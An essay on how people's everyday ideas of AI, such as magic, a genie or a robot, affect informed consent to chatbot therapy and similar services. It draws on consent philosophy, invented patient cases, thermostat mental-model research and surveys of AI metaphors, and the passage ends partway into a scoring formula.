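# How people's prior ideas about AI affect informed consent to AI-delivered help

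## Consent, mental models and AI-delivered help

Informed consent is permission that a capable person gives voluntarily, after someone has explained the proposal and the person has, in some sense, understood it. Doctors ask for it before surgery, and researchers before a trial. Consent is now also an issue for AI-delivered interventions, such as chatbot therapy and AI tutoring, which aim to change a person's health, learning or behaviour and come mainly from an AI system rather than a human professional. People often make sense of these services through a folk concept, an everyday idea such as magic, a genie or a robot that they apply to something unfamiliar. If that idea is wrong about the service, they may not know what they have agreed to.

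Suppose a clinic offers a man with low mood a six-week course of therapy exercises delivered by a chatbot. He downloads the app, scrolls past two pages of terms and taps "I agree". He thinks of the chatbot as a kind of robot that will stick to the therapy manual and cannot judge him, and he assumes nobody else will see what he types. But the chatbot may depart from any manual, and staff at the company that runs it may be able to read his messages.

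Writers on medical ethics usually divide informed consent into capacity, voluntariness, disclosure, understanding and authorisation. The man has capacity if he can weigh up the offer and decide, and low mood alone does not remove that ability. His choice is voluntary if nobody coerces him, but this could be in doubt if he fears losing his place in the queue for a human therapist by saying no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a similar case in which a doctor invites her own patient into a study and he worries that his care will suffer if he declines. Disclosure is what the clinic and the app tell him, and understanding is what he takes in. Authorisation is the act of giving permission, which can be a signature, an arm stretched out for a needle or a tap on a screen.

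According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a substantial intervention in a capable adult's body or private sphere is normally impermissible without sufficiently informed and voluntary consent, even when it would do them good. Valid consent is consent that makes such an act permissible. On this account, a person consents to something under a certain description, which matters a good deal for AI. The man agreed to exercises with a robot that keeps his secrets. Whether he also agreed to the service he will really get depends on how much understanding consent requires, which philosophers dispute.

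### What a mental model is

A mental model is a person's working idea of how something operates, which they use to predict what it will do. In a well-known example, *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) describes two theories that people use to understand their thermostats. Kempton drew on interviews with Michigan residents, 12 of whom talked in detail about their thermostats, and on two years of automatic recordings of thermostat settings in 26 New Jersey houses. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it steady. The furnace runs at a constant rate, so a higher setting makes it run longer but does not make it heat any faster. In the valve theory, the dial works like a tap, and turning it up makes more heat flow.

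A well-educated man in his thirties, whom Kempton calls Bill, held the valve theory. He compared the thermostat dial to a car's gas pedal. If he felt cold, he might turn it up high to get a lot of warm air quickly, then turn it down. Heating engineers consider this theory wrong. Kempton roughly estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of it, based on his own interviews, a study of 38 rural houses in Wales and a survey of 43 college students.

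Many people kept a false theory of a device they adjusted every day, largely because it led them to good decisions. Valve theorists turn the heat up in cold weather, which is right in many houses because outlying rooms cool down even when the thermostat's own room does not. They turn it up high when they come in from the cold, and a spell of extra-warm air does make a chilled person comfortable sooner. They also expect a lower setting at night to save fuel, and it does. One woman told Kempton that her husband disagreed, arguing that the furnace would use up any savings reheating the house in the morning. He was reasoning from the feedback theory and understood the mechanism correctly, but he reached the wrong conclusion because he had no theory of how a warmer house loses more heat. The valve theory's main drawbacks were needless adjustments and some wasted fuel when people forgot to turn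 the dial back down, and neither would make anyone suspect the theory.

Bill's theory also survived correction. He had heard his parents' furnace switching itself on and off at night, and decided that theirs must be a more sophisticated kind. Kempton's questions briefly led him to the feedback theory, but seven months later he said that he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old habits. Throughout, he described himself as ignorant about thermostats. A person who says "I have no idea how it works" may therefore be acting on a detailed picture, and may treat a new fact as an exception to it. Adding a paragraph of disclosure may not be enough to fix such a misunderstanding.

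The heating evidence has limits. Kempton could not interview the New Jersey households, and he noted that a family quarrel over the temperature could also produce frequent changes. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* (Aragon, James and Gauthier, 2022) followed radiator settings in 47 care-home flats for a year. About half the households (49%) behaved as the feedback theory would predict, 26.5% made frequent changes using some strategy of their own, and the rest hardly touched the controls. The study also inferred belief from behaviour. Bill's interview is better evidence of what a mental model contains, but it covers only one person.

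A thermostat user only needs to predict what the dial will do, but someone who consents needs to know what they are letting another party do. The man with low mood could work through his exercises for weeks, get sensible replies and feel better without learning from those exchanges that a company was storing them. His skill at using the chatbot is therefore poor evidence that he understood the offer.

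### What magic, a genie and a robot imply

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked more than 12,000 Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works, and took the answers to reflect participants' mental models. The researchers told participants that accuracy was not the point, so some answers may be figures of speech that nobody would act on. The answers still show what each comparison implies about AI.

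Comparing AI to magic implies that it has power without a mechanism. One participant explained the comparison by saying, "You just ask it to do something and it does it quickly". Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, point out that a magic trick depends on the audience not knowing, or not attending to, how it works. For example, if an AI system predicts how funny a joke is, someone who knows little about AI may conclude that the system has a sense of humour and find this wondrous, while someone who knows more sees pattern matching. A person who thinks of AI as magic has no mechanism in mind, and so no particular point of failure to ask about before consenting.

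People who picture AI as a genie expect a servant that grants what they ask. One of Cheng and colleagues' participants wrote that the genie in *Aladdin* "does what it is told no matter the consequences". Another chose the genie because it can create both good and bad things. In this picture, the danger comes from a carelessly worded wish, so a user who thinks this way may look for better prompts and never wonder whether anyone else has given the system instructions.

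The idea of AI as a robot suggests that it follows fixed rules and has no feelings or bias. A participant in the same study described a robot that "processes information but has no feelings", while others thought of the Terminator. *Machine heuristic* (2024) examines the mental shortcut of that name, by which people assume that machines perform better than humans. In surveys with 1,129 participants in total, people's labels for machines included expert, efficient, rigid and fair. This shortcut may be weakening. Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) found in *Normalizing AI* that people noticed whether a source was human or AI but did not consistently prefer either.

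Some participants instead compared AI to a search engine, which implies that the answer already exists on a page somewhere and the system has only fetched it.

### How an AI service produces a reply

Most current chatbots are built on a language model, a very large set of numbers that a developer has adjusted so that the model produces a likely continuation of the text it is given. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's predictions are largely random early in training and improve as the numbers are slightly adjusted over millions of sentences. OpenAI states that the model does not keep copies of its training texts, though the company also removes duplicates from the data to reduce the risk of the model repeating it. In a later stage, the developer uses human demonstrations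 and people's comparisons between answers to steer the model towards the desired behaviour. *The surprising power of next word prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cautions that the full story is more complex than predicting the next word.

Suppose the man types that he stayed in bed until two. In a typical service, the app combines his message with other text before the model processes it. Some of that text is instructions from the operator, the company that built the app on top of a developer's model. These might limit the chatbot to certain mood exercises and require it to give a crisis number to anyone in danger. The service may also add notes or conversations from earlier weeks, and results from a web search or another company's tool. The model then generates a reply from all of this, one word or piece of a word at a time. The process is partly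 random, so the same message could get a different answer tomorrow. Other software may check the exchange, and the service may store it.

The instructions can conflict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command covering the company, the developers who build on its models (the operators described above) and the users. Neither developers nor users can override the hard safety rules, but they can change many defaults, such as tone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likewise treats itself, operators and end users as separate parties whose wishes its model has to balance. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as intended, partly because no training can cover every situation. It also notes that the assistant has only the current interaction to go on and rarely has full information about the user's circumstances. A human therapist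 might notice that a patient has lost weight, but a chatbot has that information only if someone supplies it.

Each borrowed idea partly fits this process. The robot idea fits Tully and colleagues' point that a language model can generate seemingly empathetic replies without experiencing empathy. But it wrongly implies that the model is rigid and fair. The model has no fixed script, and because it learned from human writing, it can reproduce human prejudice. The genie idea captures how readily a chatbot responds to requests but leaves out the companies whose instructions can take priority over the user's. The search-engine idea fits when the service searches the web, though even then the model composes the wording.

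### Five material facts

Nobody can learn everything about such a system, and consent does not require it. Consent requires the material facts, which are those a reasonable person would want to know when deciding whether to accept the help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as one of three legal standards for disclosure. The other two require disclosing what professionals customarily mention or what the particular patient would find relevant. Five facts about the process above meet the reasonable-person standard.

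1. What produces the reply. The words come from a trained model working under a company's instructions, and usually no clinician reads them first. A reasonable person needs this much of the mechanism, because it affects how far to rely on an answer, but does not need to know what a parameter is.

2. How the system errs, and how often. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?* warns that outputs may be "inaccurate, untruthful, and otherwise misleading". That describes kinds of error and gives no rate. The rate that matters to the man is the one for his task, such as how often the chatbot misses a sign that he is getting worse.

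3. Who sees the data. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of 28 policies and related documents from six chatbot developers, found that OpenAI and Microsoft may train models on users' data unless the user opts out. Amazon's written privacy policies did not address the matter, although a notice in its chatbot's interface did. OpenAI's notice for its health feature explains that health conversations can create memories that personalise later chats, unless the user turns memory off. Courts are another possible audience. Gulf News' *Your ChatGPT therapy chats aren't private, warns OpenAI CEO* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company could have to produce such conversations in a lawsuit, because they lack the legal privilege that protects talks with a doctor or therapist.

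4. Who is answerable. If a therapist gives harmful advice, the patient knows whose advice it was. With the chatbot, responsibility might lie with the model's developer, the operator or the clinic that recommended the app, and the man may never have heard of the developer.

5. What evidence shows that it helps. Trials of the same exercises with a human therapist do not establish that the chatbot version works. Nor does a trial of an earlier version settle the matter if the operator has since changed the model or its instructions.

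People may trust a chatbot more because their mental model of it leaves out where their data goes. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people go through a hotel booking with two chatbots and draw where their data went. Google's Gemini used Google's own hotel service, while ChatGPT used an extension from Expedia, a separate company. Participants drew simpler and more uniform pictures of the ChatGPT arrangement and trusted it more, even though it passed their details between companies. The researchers think the simpler picture led to the higher trust. That is plausible, but 21 interviews can't establish it, especially since people already had opinions about the two brands.

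### Errors in both directions

False beliefs about AI can make people too quick to accept its help or too quick to refuse it, and either decision is then uninformed. The man might sign up because he overestimates the AI, believing that a robot cannot make mistakes or that the app is as private as a consulting room. Or he might turn the course down because he underestimates it, believing that a machine can only recite canned lines, when it could have adapted the exercises to his week. Cheng and colleagues describe both dangers, over-reliance and missed benefits. In slides for an October 2025 webinar, Tully and colleagues note that people have for decades shown "algorithm aversion", a preference for human over algorithmic decision-makers, which can lead them to use AI products too little.

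The folk concept alone does not determine the direction of the error. The belief that a robot has no feelings could attract a man who is ashamed to talk to a person and put off another who wants sympathy. Someone can also overrate the app's privacy while underrating its exercises. True statements can mislead people too. A person who has learned that chatbots "just predict the next word" may infer that they cannot say anything useful, much as the husband in Kempton's study went from a correct account of the thermostat to a false belief about fuel.

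If a patient accepts a chatbot course because of a serious mistake, his consent may be invalid and the clinic may lack the permission it thought it had, but a refusal based on a mistake still stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a capable patient who refuses safe, beneficial and urgent surgery because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact. His decision is uninformed, but current medical practice forbids operating on him against his will. Similarly, a clinic can correct a patient's false belief about a chatbot course and offer the course again, but it cannot enrol him without his agreement.

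## How much a person must understand for consent to count

The man who joined the chatbot course had several facts wrong. Whether he still gave the clinic permission when he tapped "I agree" depends on how much he needed to understand, and philosophers disagree widely about that. Consent cannot require complete knowledge. Millum and Bromwich (2018) point out in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* that nobody knows everything about an experimental vaccine, because researchers run the trial to find out more. But consent does require some understanding. If a woman asks to kiss a man and he thinks she is asking whether he is warm enough, his "yes" is not consent.

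Setting the required level of understanding too high has drawbacks. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, notes that patients and research volunteers regularly fail to understand basic facts that staff have told them. Many mistake a research study for personal treatment, which researchers call the therapeutic misconception. If valid consent requires people to understand those facts, clinicians often act without permission. And if no feasible reform could produce that understanding, insisting on it would rule out valuable treatment and research.

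Dougherty distinguishes two things a person might have to understand: a rudimentary description of the act, such as a needle going into an arm, and the act's context, meaning its purposes, risks and benefits, and similar information about the alternatives. For the chatbot course, a rudimentary description would be that a computer program will send exercises and reply to messages for six weeks. The context would include how often the program misses a sign that someone is getting worse, and how long the wait is for a human therapist. Most of the dispute is about whether a person must also understand the context for consent to count.

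### Accounts that ask for broad understanding

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), treat consent as autonomous authorisation, in which a person permits something as part of running their own life. Someone who decides on the basis of a serious mistake about the risks has not authorised the act autonomously. Faden and Beauchamp therefore require the person to understand the nature of the act, its purpose, risks and benefits, and the alternatives. The understanding can come from any source, so a heart surgeon who needs heart surgery may be able to consent without any explanation.

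The link between understanding and autonomy is open to question. Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that ignorance and false beliefs can undermine a person's consent without making the decision less autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another difficulty. A patient hears a simple explanation that she could follow if she tried, but she does not try and consents anyway. It seems unfair to blame the doctor for the patient's uninformed choice. A defender of Faden and Beauchamp can reply that the doctor still has a reason to explain again, because the patient's autonomy matters. Or they can reply that a real opportunity to understand is enough to give the patient autonomy over the decision, but this is a large concession, because it accepts consent from people who understand very little.

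In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Manson and O'Neill treat consent as a communicative exchange in which one person waives particular rights and obligations in a controlled and specific way. They argue that consent can never be fully specific or fully explicit. On Dougherty's reading, the exchange succeeds only if the patient understands what the clinician has to disclose, including the risks and alternatives. A clinic that gives a patient an accurate notice therefore doesn't get valid consent if he takes in none of it, because it hasn't communicated anything to him. This reading may be stricter than Manson and O'Neill's own view, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the same book for an argument that ready access to information about risks is enough to restore trust and deter abuse.

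### Accounts that ask for a basic description

In *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, Sreenivasan (2007) argues that the usual view that valid consent requires understanding confuses an ethical aspiration with a minimum standard. Researchers should try to make volunteers understand, but consent can still be valid when they don't succeed. Sreenivasan also objects that the usual view makes researchers wholly responsible for volunteers' understanding and would stop many ethical studies. For Sreenivasan, a volunteer needs to know what it means to consent and to have a basic description of what will happen, for example that there will be injections.

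Sreenivasan's argument relies on independent review, which an app may not have had. As Millum and Bromwich report it, the argument concerns trials that independent reviewers have properly assessed and found to offer participants a favourable balance of risk and direct benefit. Joining such a trial is in a person's medical interests whether or not they understand the risks. If nobody outside the company has checked a therapy chatbot, a user who misunderstands its risks lacks that protection.

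Millum and Bromwich require almost as little understanding, for different reasons. They say a person must understand that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are being asked to consent to. Most patients who sign a form before surgery know what the signature means, but someone who taps "I agree" only to clear a box from the screen may not realise that they are permitting anything.

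Most mistakes about AI concern what the person is agreeing to. In *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, Millum and Bromwich (2021) explain why a person can know what they are agreeing to without knowing the risks. Someone can agree to take a drug from a researcher while still wondering what the risks are, but not while still having to ask what the researcher is proposing to do. Likewise, a car owner can lend the car for an hour without knowing why the borrower wants it.

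On this view, the person needs to understand how consenting changes what the other party is allowed to do. Consent to a blood test lets one doctor put a needle into the patient's arm and take some blood. It does not let her hug him or let anyone else take his blood.

### Three patients with the wrong picture

Millum and Bromwich test these ideas on invented patients, three of whom have a false idea of what they are accepting. Miguel has stage IV lung cancer, and his oncologist invites him to join an early trial of an experimental vaccine. He is very unlikely to benefit. She gives him a full consent form, talks him through the main points and leaves time for questions. After the first injection, she asks whether he is worried about the risks. The question surprises him, because he is sure the vaccine is safe, given that she is a doctor.

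Miguel's idea of what doctors do overrode what his own doctor told him. Faden and Beauchamp would have to call his consent invalid because he missed the main risks. He understood enough by Millum and Bromwich's three conditions, provided he knew he was agreeing to injections of an experimental vaccine. A person who assumes a clinic would never recommend an unsafe app makes the same mistake as Miguel.

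A doctor asks a patient, "May I draw your blood?" He believes she is an artist in her spare time and thinks she wants to sketch it, so he says yes. He has not given her permission to put a needle into his vein and remove blood, because the two of them do not share an understanding of the acts that would violate his rights without permission. An AI coaching service that invites people to "talk to your coach" could cause a similar failure. A user who thinks the coach is a human professional has not agreed to confide in an AI.

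Vincent's case is harder. Dr Al-Bishi wants to take a sample of his arm muscle and asks whether she may insert a needle. He agrees, imagining the slim needle used for blood tests, but a muscle biopsy needs a much larger one. The form describes the needle accurately and she has offered to show him the equipment, but he is squeamish and does not look. He would have refused if he had known the needle's size.

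Millum and Bromwich hold that two people can communicate successfully without picturing the same thing. Someone who texts "I'm outside waiting in my car" has succeeded even if the reader imagines a red Corvette and finds a white Mini. What Vincent consented to depends on what he and the doctor each meant by "needle". If he took it to mean any medical needle, he consented to the large one, however much it surprised him. If he took it to mean only the blood-test kind and the doctor meant the biopsy needle, communication failed and he consented to nothing. If she had instead meant medical needles in general, he would have consented only to the small needle.

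On this account, then, a false picture invalidates consent when the person uses it to decide what the words cover. But Vincent may never have decided this. He pictured a syringe, and there may be no fact about whether he treated it as an example or as a limit. Millum and Bromwich accept that a doctor can sometimes find out what a patient has understood only by asking further questions, and a person signing up to an app often has nobody to ask them.

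### What the provider has to disclose

Millum and Bromwich combine this low requirement for understanding with a demanding one for disclosure. In one variation on Miguel's case, Dr Llewellyn tells him about two risks, and nobody has yet discovered a third. In another, she knows about the third but doesn't tell him. Miguel understands the same things in both versions, but his consent seems valid only in the first. The difference must lie in what Dr Llewellyn did, which was to take control of his decision by withholding the risk.

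The comparison raises a problem for the view that Miguel must understand every fact relevant to his decision, because on that view nobody could consent to an experimental drug with undiscovered risks. Requiring him to understand only the relevant facts that his doctor knows gives the right answers but does not explain why her knowledge should affect how much he must understand.

A provider can take control in this way without any bad intent. *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (Bromwich and Millum, 2013) describes a 1963 experiment at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn, in which researchers injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients and told them only that it was a skin test for immunity or resistance. The researchers said they wanted to avoid needless anxiety. But if they expected the word "cancer" to frighten patients, they had good reason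 to think it would affect the patients' decisions.

Millum and Bromwich (2021) hold that a provider must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the person's decision, and judges that the person would reasonably expect to hear it. What people already believe therefore affects what she must tell them. A blood test usually needs little explanation, but where people believe that others use blood in sorcery, a researcher may have to explain exactly what will happen to the sample.

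A provider who learns that many people share a misconception also has to adapt their explanation. Bromwich and Millum imagine Dr Singh, who hears at a conference how many patients mistake research for treatment but keeps recruiting them as before. They argue that she has failed in her duty to disclose, because she now knows that many patients will not understand her usual explanation. By the same reasoning, an operator whose own research shows that many users think nobody can read their messages should not rely on its standard privacy notice.

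The duty is only to give people a fair opportunity to understand. In another of Bromwich and Millum's cases, Dawn glances at a clear, readable consent form for an asthma study, gets bored and goes back to watching television. She later tells the researcher that it all seems straightforward. Bromwich and Millum think her consent may be perfectly valid, although she may have made a poor decision.

### Separate conditions for telling and understanding

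Dougherty doubts that every failure to disclose is wrong because it controls the other person. A researcher who doesn't hand out information sheets because nobody reads them is not controlling anyone, but has still let the volunteers down. Dougherty argues instead that people who seek consent have a duty to put the other person in a good enough position to choose. If a doctor doesn't tell a man that removing his prostate will make him sterile, and the man would have refused had he known, the doctor cannot justify the operation by pointing to the man's signature.

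The duty to inform people extends only to what can reasonably be expected. A researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900 could not have warned of dangers that nobody had discovered, but by 2000 those dangers were known. People can also choose not to learn some facts. A volunteer who skips an information sheet of reasonable length is usually responsible for not knowing what it said.

Dougherty argues that some facts are so important that a person must understand them for consent to count. In one example, a refugee is trapped in a shelter partly destroyed by mortar fire, and the medic who finds them does not speak their language. Moving the refugee now carries a 50% risk of paralysis. Engineers could move them safely later, but there is a 10% chance that the shelter will collapse first and kill them. The medic could also prop up the building, but this would crush the refugee's foot.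 The medic can convey only the idea of moving them, using gestures, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up.

The medic has explained as much as anyone could, but Dougherty holds that the thumbs-up is not valid consent, because the refugee does not know about the risk of paralysis or the other options. The medic must instead act in the refugee's best interests. The example is most persuasive if waiting is the better option, since a thumbs-up from someone who does not know that moving might paralyse them seems a poor reason to move them. If moving them at once is best, the medic should do it anyway, so it is hard to tell whether the thumbs-up counted as consent.

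Dougherty concludes from such cases that consent is valid only if the person understands the major risks and benefits and knows that alternatives exist. This holds even if the provider tried hard to explain them. Providers must also disclose lesser facts, such as the exact nature of minor side effects, but a patient can give valid consent without understanding those.

Dougherty is less sure that consent always requires a rudimentary description of the act. Suppose a friend asks Cameron for permission to do something as a surprise. Cameron agrees, and seems to have consented without knowing what will happen. A defender of the requirement can reply that Cameron has a rough idea of what counts as a friendly surprise, and could fairly object that a punch was not what they had agreed to. The friend might instead stroke a tendon in Cameron's forearm so that the fingers curl, which Cameron had no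 idea was possible. Here the defender can say that Cameron did not consent, but that the friend acted permissibly because Cameron wanted a new experience. Dougherty leans towards accepting these replies but finds the argument finely balanced.

A user who taps "I agree" without reading the terms permits things without knowing what they are, within limits that depend on what people expect such terms to contain. Storing messages probably falls within those limits for most users, but publishing them would not.

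### Three people and one chatbot

In an invented example, Maya, George and Rosa all have low mood and agree to use the same therapy chatbot for six weeks. A plain, one-page notice explains that a language model writes the replies under the company's instructions, that it missed some signs of worsening illness in testing, and that company staff may read conversations. All three read the notice quickly and can ask questions, but each keeps the idea of AI they already had. The company has no reason to suspect that their ideas haven't changed.

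Maya thinks of AI as magic and believes the chatbot will sense it if she becomes seriously unwell. She has had severe depression before, and if she had understood that the chatbot could miss a relapse, she would have waited for a human therapist.

George thinks of the chatbot as a genie that does whatever he asks and obeys nobody else. He is wrong, because the company's instructions also shape the replies and can take priority over his. But he only wants the exercises, and would have accepted the course even if he had known this.

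Staff can read what Rosa types to the AI, but she thinks of it as a robot with no human involved, so she believes nobody will read her messages. She intends to write about an affair and would have refused consent if she had known.

The philosophers were writing mainly about medicine and research, so the table applies their principles to a case that they do not discuss.

| Account | Maya (magic) | George (genie) | Rosa (robot) |
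|---|---|---|---|
| Faden and Beauchamp | Invalid: she misunderstands a risk that would have changed her mind | Probably valid: his mistake makes no difference to his choice | Invalid: she misunderstands a fact that would have changed her mind |
| Manson and O'Neill, as Dougherty reads them | Invalid: the warning did not get across | Doubtful: the point about instructions did not get across, but he may not have needed it | Invalid: the point about staff did not get across |
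| Sreenivasan | Valid, if independent reviewers have found the risks and benefits acceptable | Valid, on the same condition | Valid for the exercises on the same condition; unclear for staff reading her messages |
| Millum and Bromwich | Valid: she knows what she is permitting | Valid: he knows what he is permitting | Valid for the exercises; invalid for staff reading her messages |
| Dougherty | Invalid, if a missed relapse is a major risk | Valid: the company told him, and the fact is not a major risk | Invalid for staff reading her messages, and perhaps for the exercises too |

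The accounts differ most on Maya's case, because her mistake is entirely about risk. Rosa's case shows that even an undemanding account can be strict about privacy. Reading someone's private messages requires its own permission, and Rosa took the offer to exclude it, much as Vincent may have taken "needle" to exclude the large kind. George's belief is as false as the others', but it weakens his consent only slightly because nothing he cares about depends on it.

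If the company had survey results showing that many users expect the chatbot to notice a relapse, Bromwich and Millum's argument about Dr Singh would apply to Maya's case. If the company then left its notice unchanged, her consent could be invalid because of a failure of disclosure, even though she understood enough.

### Why people can accept medicines they do not understand

Few people who take a painkiller could say how it works, yet their consent seems valid. It is hard to see why people should need to know how a chatbot works to consent to its help.

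The comparison does show that consent does not require knowledge of the mechanism for its own sake. In *A Puzzle about Consent in Research and in Practice*, Chwang argues that what a provider must disclose depends on what the person needs to know to decide. Someone deciding whether to take a tablet mostly needs to know what it is likely to do to them. Dougherty points out that a patient who cannot follow an explanation of an operation's side effects may still know how likely bad outcomes are and how serious they would be. That can be enough for the patient to accept the risk.

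A person can give informed consent without knowing how something works only if they believe what they are told about its risks. A patient with no theory of how a tablet works can accept the figures in the leaflet. Someone who believes that a herbal remedy is harmless because it is natural may ignore the leaflet. Maya is in the same position, because she thinks that magic does not miss things. A person who works out the risk from a false idea of how something works does not understand the risk either.

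One way to check whether a mistaken idea of the mechanism matters to consent is to imagine correcting only that idea and see whether the person's expectations change. A chemistry lesson wouldn't change the relief or side effects most people expect from a painkiller. But if Maya learned how a language model produces its replies, she would probably stop assuming that it would notice a relapse.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal that fits this difference, under which consent remains valid when people know they understand poorly and withhold judgement accordingly. A user who thinks "I don't know how this works, and it may get things wrong" would meet that standard, but Maya would not. However, what people say about their own ignorance is weak evidence, as Kempton found with Bill and his thermostat.

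Chatbot users also have to rely on a theory of how the help works more often than people taking tablets do. They have to judge each reply, often with little to go on except a general idea of how the system works, while a patient can swallow a tablet without judging it first. Chatbots also carry a privacy risk that tablets don't. Who can read a conversation depends on how the company has built the service, so a user who misunderstands this part of the mechanism will misjudge that risk. The comparison with medicines would be much stronger if operators published error rates for particular tasks, as leaflets list side effects. A user who knew that a chatbot missed, say, one relapse in ten would not need to know why it missed them.

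Some people care about how help is delivered, as well as whether it works. A vegetarian may refuse a safe gelatine capsule, and a widow may not want to discuss her grief with a machine even if it responds well. Millum and Bromwich consider a version of Miguel who is terrified of beards and would have refused to join the trial if he had known that its lead researcher had one. They think his consent is valid because it never occurred to Dr Llewellyn that this might matter. That reasoning doesn't extend to the operator of a therapy chatbot, who has good reason to expect that some people will care whether they are talking to a machine.

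### Valid consent, blame and good decisions

A person's misunderstanding raises three separate questions: whether the consent was valid, whether the provider did wrong, and whether the decision was a good one. Dr Al-Bishi had no reason to suspect Vincent's mistake, so she did nothing wrong, but his consent may still have been invalid. Conversely, Millum and Bromwich think that if Dr Llewellyn deliberately hides a risk that Miguel has already learned about elsewhere, his consent is valid but she has treated him disrespectfully.

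Whether consent is valid still matters when nobody is to blame. Millum and Bromwich discuss a case from Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer in which a man asks to borrow a lawn blower, and the owner says yes because she mishears him and thinks he wants the lawn mower. He does nothing wrong by taking the blower. But if he had asked to keep it, she would have grounds to ask for it back because her consent was invalid. Rosa could similarly ask the company to stop reading her messages and delete its copies, even if it had acted in good faith.

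A provider can also be at fault for what it does not know. Bromwich and Millum describe a researcher who has failed to keep up with the medical literature and so does not mention a well-known risk. She has breached a professional duty, but the patient's consent may still be valid because she was not controlling his decision. They are more critical of a researcher who chooses not to find out about a risk, because that choice does give her control. An operator that decided not to measure how often its chatbot misses a relapse, in case the results discouraged people from using it, would be acting like the second researcher.

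Sometimes a provider should not go ahead even though the person has validly consented. Millum and Bromwich imagine Billy, who is about to join an early trial of a brain implant for epilepsy. He stares out of the window while the doctor explains the procedure, barely looks at the form and asks nothing. He may know enough to give valid consent, but they think it would be wrong to enrol him, because clinicians also have a duty to help people decide well. That duty grows with the stakes, and they suggest that researchers should sometimes test what participants have understood. Providers would need to check users' understanding far less for a chatbot that offers sleep tips than for one that someone with Maya's history might use in place of a therapist.

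The quality of a decision is also different from its outcome. Maya might finish the course feeling better and never relapse, but she would still have taken a risk that she did not know about and would not have accepted.

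## What surveys and interviews show people believe AI is

Maya, George and Rosa are invented, but real people also compare AI to magic, a genie and a robot. Surveys give a rough idea of how many. When Americans could describe AI in their own words, about one in 16 compared it to something supernatural. The mistaken belief that a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database seems to be far more common. In a 2025 poll, 45% of American adults held it.

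### What people compare AI to

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten named chatbots. Another 8% named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, 7% named images and videos, and 3% named search engines. No supernatural idea reached 3%, the lowest share that Pew lists, but people had little reason to mention one because the question asked about technology.

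A clinic that offers a patient "an AI programme" can't assume that the patient is thinking of a chatbot, since most respondents thought of something else first. About half of the adults in the survey did not use chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, 2026).

Cheng and colleagues asked for a metaphor in a more open way. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked 12,933 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They discarded 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's own, and ended up with 11,790 valid metaphors. Software grouped the answers by similar meaning, and the researchers then discussed and merged the groups until they had 20. Ten of these appear below, each with a participant's words.

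| Metaphor | Share | One participant's words |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | "the more you put into it the more you get out of it" |
| Brain | 10% | "an external brain you can access to help you solve problems" |
| Search engine | 9% | "if google pretended to be a human" |
| Assistant | 8% | "can be prone to making mistakes" |
| Robot | 8% | "a robot that tries to think" |
| Computer | 7% | "a computer actively thinking" |
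| Library | 5% | "a librarian that can recite information about every book on the shelves" |
| Genie, wizard or fortune-teller | 4% | "a wizard in a vast library of spells" |
| God | 1% | "It knows everything" |
| Folklore figure | 1% | "there to help you with whatever you need" |

Genies, gods and folklore figures together make up 717 answers, or about 6%. Search engines and libraries, which both hold information that other people wrote, make up 1,639, or about 14%.

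These participants were not typical of the patients a clinic might treat. About 68% had at least a bachelor's degree, a much larger share than in the US population, and their average age was 38. People who rarely go online would have had no chance to take part. Cheng and colleagues describe the sample as nationally representative, including for education, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

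Their findings about who chose "genie" are also shaky. They report that women, non-binary people and non-white participants chose it disproportionately often, but their breakdown by gender and ethnicity puts it in the top three for white men and Asian men, and for no group of women. A clinic that used a patient's background to guess what they think AI is would often be wrong.

Teenagers in Turkey gave answers similar to those of the Americans. Özbay (2026), in *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students*, asked pupils aged 14 to 18 in the town of Artvin to complete the sentence "Generative artificial intelligence is like … because …". Özbay sorted the 332 usable answers into ten categories, none of them magical. Of these answers, 18.4% compared AI to a book, encyclopedia or other store of knowledge, and 17.8% to a brain or a wise person. About 12% compared it to a teacher, about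 12% to an assistant, and 7.5% to Google, computers or similar technology. Another 6.9% compared it to a friend or another close relationship, a category that included "psychologist".

The pupils wrote their answers in classrooms in late 2025, and the setting may have made them think of books and teachers. They came from only four schools. Still, in two countries and two age groups, more pupils compared AI to a store of information than to a genie.

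### How human-like and warm the comparisons were

Cheng and colleagues also wanted to know whether people were coming to see AI as more human. Instead of asking them, they scored the metaphors by computer. For human-likeness, they used a language model that estimates how well a word fits a gap in a sentence. They removed "AI" from each metaphor and compared the probability of a human pronoun in the gap with the probability of "it":

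A = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)]

A metaphor counted as human-like if A was above zero. "AI is a teacher" counts because "he is a teacher" is much more probable than "it is a teacher".

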